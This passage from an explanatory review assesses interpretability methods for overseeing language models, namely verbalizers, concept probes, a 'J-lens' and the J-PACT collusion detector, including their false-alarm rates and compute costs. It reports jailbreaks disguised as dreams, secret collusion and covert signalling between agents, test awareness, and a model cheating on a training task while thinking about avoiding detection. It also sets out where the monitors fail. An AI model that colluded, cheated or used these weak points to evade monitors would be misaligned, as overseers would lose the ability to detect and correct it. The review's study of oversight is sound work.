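$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ scores 32,768 concepts, TopK sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the result back into a vector. A decoder, a lightly modified copy of Llama, receives these vectors and a question about what the model is doing. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit the question.

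The researchers first train the encoder and decoder together on web text. Llama reads 32 tokens, the encoder compresses the activations for the last 16, and the decoder predicts the 16 tokens that follow. The researchers then train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its users.

One test used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful information. Huang and colleagues took 50 harmful requests, such as instructions for a bomb, and disguised each in three ways. For requests disguised as dreams, the decoder identified the harmful action in 50% of cases, while every other method, including asking Llama itself, was below 30%. On another disguise, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the decoder's success, so a list that short can leave out important concepts. The 50% figure counts only hits, and an overseer would also need to know how often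 the decoder reports a bomb when the user has asked for a harmless dream story.

The concept list is supposed to let people check the decoder's answers, but the check can be weak. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety. The researchers asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, and the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the strongest concepts included legal contexts. That description also covered full stops and references to future events, so the concept could be active for reasons unrelated to liability.

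A second example has better support. Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The decoder's output mentioned dates or times in about 30% of these cases, while date-related concepts were active in over 90%. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error, which is evidence that the concept affects the answer.

### Probes for concepts chosen in advance

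An overseer who already knows what to look for can train a probe for each concept. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) want to make this practical for monitoring many concepts at once. They have built probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. For each concept, a language model wrote thousands of pairs of short texts with similar sentence structure, only one of which expressed the concept. In Llama 3 8B, the ambition probe was 91% accurate at a middle layer and 92% at the last.

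Most of that accuracy may come from the words themselves. A probe on the average of the input vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached 87%. Averaging worked badly on longer texts, but a probe on the latest token followed the concept. In a test on 50 stories, each with 32 sentences of which only two expressed ambition, the probe's average output rose above 0.5 at those two sentences and fell afterwards.

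In these tests, text the model has just read implies the concept, so the results don't show whether the probe would detect an ambition that the model has but doesn't express. The test texts also came from the same generator as the training texts, so accuracy on real conversations may be lower.

False alarms accumulate as the number of probes grows. If 100 probes each raised a false alarm on 9% of harmless passages, a harmless passage would set off nine alarms on average, and an overseer would soon stop reading them.

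### Agents that work together in secret

In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) looked for collusion between copies of one model. In each run, four agents discussed a task in public, and in some runs two of them had private instructions to work against it. The main model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters. The researchers read the lens just before each agent replied and looked for words suggesting misrepresentation, concealment or remorse. They found at least one such word in 86 of 100 colluding agents, compared with 33 of 100 agents in the same position with honest instructions. Words of remorse alone appeared in 51 colluding agents and three honest ones.

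These figures probably overstate how well the method works, since the researchers chose the words from the colluders' own readouts. The colluders were also instructed to mislead the others, so a word may appear because the prompt introduced the idea, as with the citrus fruits.

A card-counting game gives better evidence that the model uses what the lens reads. One agent signals through innocent-sounding remarks whether the count is negative, neutral or "hot", and its partner has to decode the signal. Swapping the "Negative" and "HOT" J-lens directions in the partner made it read 57% of the negative hands as hot, up from 2%. Swapping the directions for random pairs of words had no such effect. The swap excluded the final token position, so it didn't act directly where the partner gave its answer.

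The researchers also built a detector, J-PACT, that needs no examples of collusion. It looks for concepts that two agents share with each other more than with the rest. Let $z_{i,c}$ be concept $c$'s share of agent $i$'s J-space readout. For agents $i$ and $j$ in a group of $N$, the detector computes

$$g_{ij,c} = \sqrt{z_{i,c}\,z_{j,c}}, \qquad r_{ij,c} = \max\Big(0,\; g_{ij,c} - \frac{1}{2(N-2)}\sum_{k \neq i,j}(g_{ik,c} + g_{jk,c})\Big)$$

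Suppose "mislead" makes up 9% of agent A's readout, 4% of B's, 1% of C's and none of D's. Then $g$ is 0.06 for A and B, and it averages 0.0125 over the four pairs that match A or B with C or D. Subtracting that average from 0.06 leaves 0.0475. If the word made up 4% of each of the four readouts, the difference would be zero. The detector averages these differences over concepts, layers and turns, then reports the pair with the highest score.

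The table shows AUROC averaged over four models, with 0.5 for guessing. The trained probes had learned from labelled examples of collusion.

| Setting | J-PACT | Trained probes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the same role, three rounds | 0.921 | 0.993 |
| Card counting, seven rounds | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Agents with different roles, one round | 0.519 | 0.729 |

J-PACT fails in the last setting because agents such as a programmer and a reviewer may share concepts for innocent reasons. Having only one round to observe also makes collusion harder to detect. The failure is a serious limitation if companies give their agents different jobs. With four agents, J-PACT also can't distinguish the colluding pair from the other two, because each pair is the other's comparison group.

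### How many alarms would be false

The usefulness of any of these readings depends on how common the behaviour is. If a share $\pi$ of agents collude, and a reading flags a share $h$ of colluders and $f$ of honest agents, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

This example assumes, generously, that the rates from the DeepSeek experiment hold elsewhere. If 10 of 10,000 agents collude, looking for any of the suspicious words catches about nine of the colluders but also flags almost 3,300 honest agents. The table shows the share of alarms that are correct under this rule and under a stricter one that counts only words of remorse.

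| Share of agents that collude | Any suspicious word (86% against 33%) | Remorse only (51% against 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 94% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.7% |

An auditor investigating a known incident may be in something like the 50% case, because she already has good reason to suspect the agent. The reading then strengthens her suspicion considerably. For someone monitoring ordinary traffic, nearly every alarm would be false.

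For half of the alarms to be correct when one agent in 1,000 colludes, the remorse rule would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%. A test on 100 honest agents can't establish such a low rate, because even if none of them set off an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 3%. To be reasonably sure the rate is low enough, we would need to test about 6,000 honest agents without a false alarm.

### The cost of reading every token

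Monitoring ordinary traffic also means running the lens all the time. For an activation of $d$ numbers, a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers, reading $K$ layers in full adds roughly this fraction to the computation for each token:

$$\frac{K(d+V)}{12Ld}$$

For GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), that is 17% of the model's own computation for one layer and more than four times the model's own computation for all 24. Most of the extra computation comes from scoring the whole vocabulary. An overseer can instead prepare J-lens vectors for a fixed list of words, which reduces each reading to one dot product. With 1,000 words and five layers, the extra computation is below 2%. In timed runs, the slowdown doesn't fall below about 1.2% even for short lists, because each extra operation takes time to start. By the same arithmetic, the 1,000-word list would add less than 0.1% to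 the computation of a model with 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers.

Checking a fixed list of words takes little compute, but someone has to choose the words beforehand, so the lens can no longer reveal something unexpected. If the list contains only violent words and the monitor applies softmax to those alone, their probabilities must add up to 100% even when the user has asked about the weather. Using the raw scores or including neutral words for comparison avoids this problem.

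Nanda reports that fitting the lens beforehand took about an hour for a model with 397 billion parameters, using eight high-end graphics processors and only four prompts. A verbalizer takes far more compute to run than the lens, because it has to generate several paragraphs for each activation.

### A source of hypotheses or an alarm

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-lens could screen models for unwanted aims acquired in training. Nanda expects it to be most useful for suggesting explanations that an auditor hadn't considered. He expects many false positives, doesn't expect it to flag everything important, and wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in any particular investigation. They disagree less than it sounds, because Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the J-space. The base-rate example favours the use Nanda expects, at least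 until someone measures false alarms on a large amount of ordinary traffic.

Some uses can tolerate a few wrong readings. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple score for test awareness from how much higher "fictional" and "simulation" ranked in the lens than 100 unrelated words. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real use. The average score fell on all eleven, significantly on eight. If false alarms are equally common before and after the rewriting, they don't affect the difference, so a developer could use the score to compare two versions of a test.

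The score is less reliable for classifying single cases. Six of 16 evaluations scored no higher than ordinary conversations with Claude. On Opus 4.6 transcripts, the score agreed fairly well with verbalizer readings of test awareness (AUROC 0.853), but the two methods could share some errors. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, verbalizer readings suggested that Claude thought it was being evaluated on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

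Gurnee and colleagues also gave the lens to an automated auditor, which had to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. This auditor did about as well as one with a verbalizer on four of the six transcripts. The verbalizer had an advantage because the accepted answers came from a study that used verbalizers.

In one disagreement, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. and the model replied in Russian. According to the verbalizer, the model had represented the user as Russian from the start. The lens showed nothing specifically Russian before the word "vodka". The benchmark counts this as a failure of the lens, but the verbalizer may have been wrong.

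Developers have begun to use such readings in audits of new models and report some of them in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and risks. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looked in the model's activations for signs that it was aware of being tested but didn't say so, and studied the effects of suppressing that awareness. Anthropic reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, verbalizer readings indicated that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. Such a reading could make the incident look more serious, but these examples don't show that a reading has been the deciding factor in whether a developer judged a model fit for release.

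The clearest practical result comes from an early version of Opus 4.6 that answered English questions in other languages. Anthropic credits verbalizers with helping its researchers find the training data that caused this. The researchers used the readings to decide where to look, and could then check the data itself.
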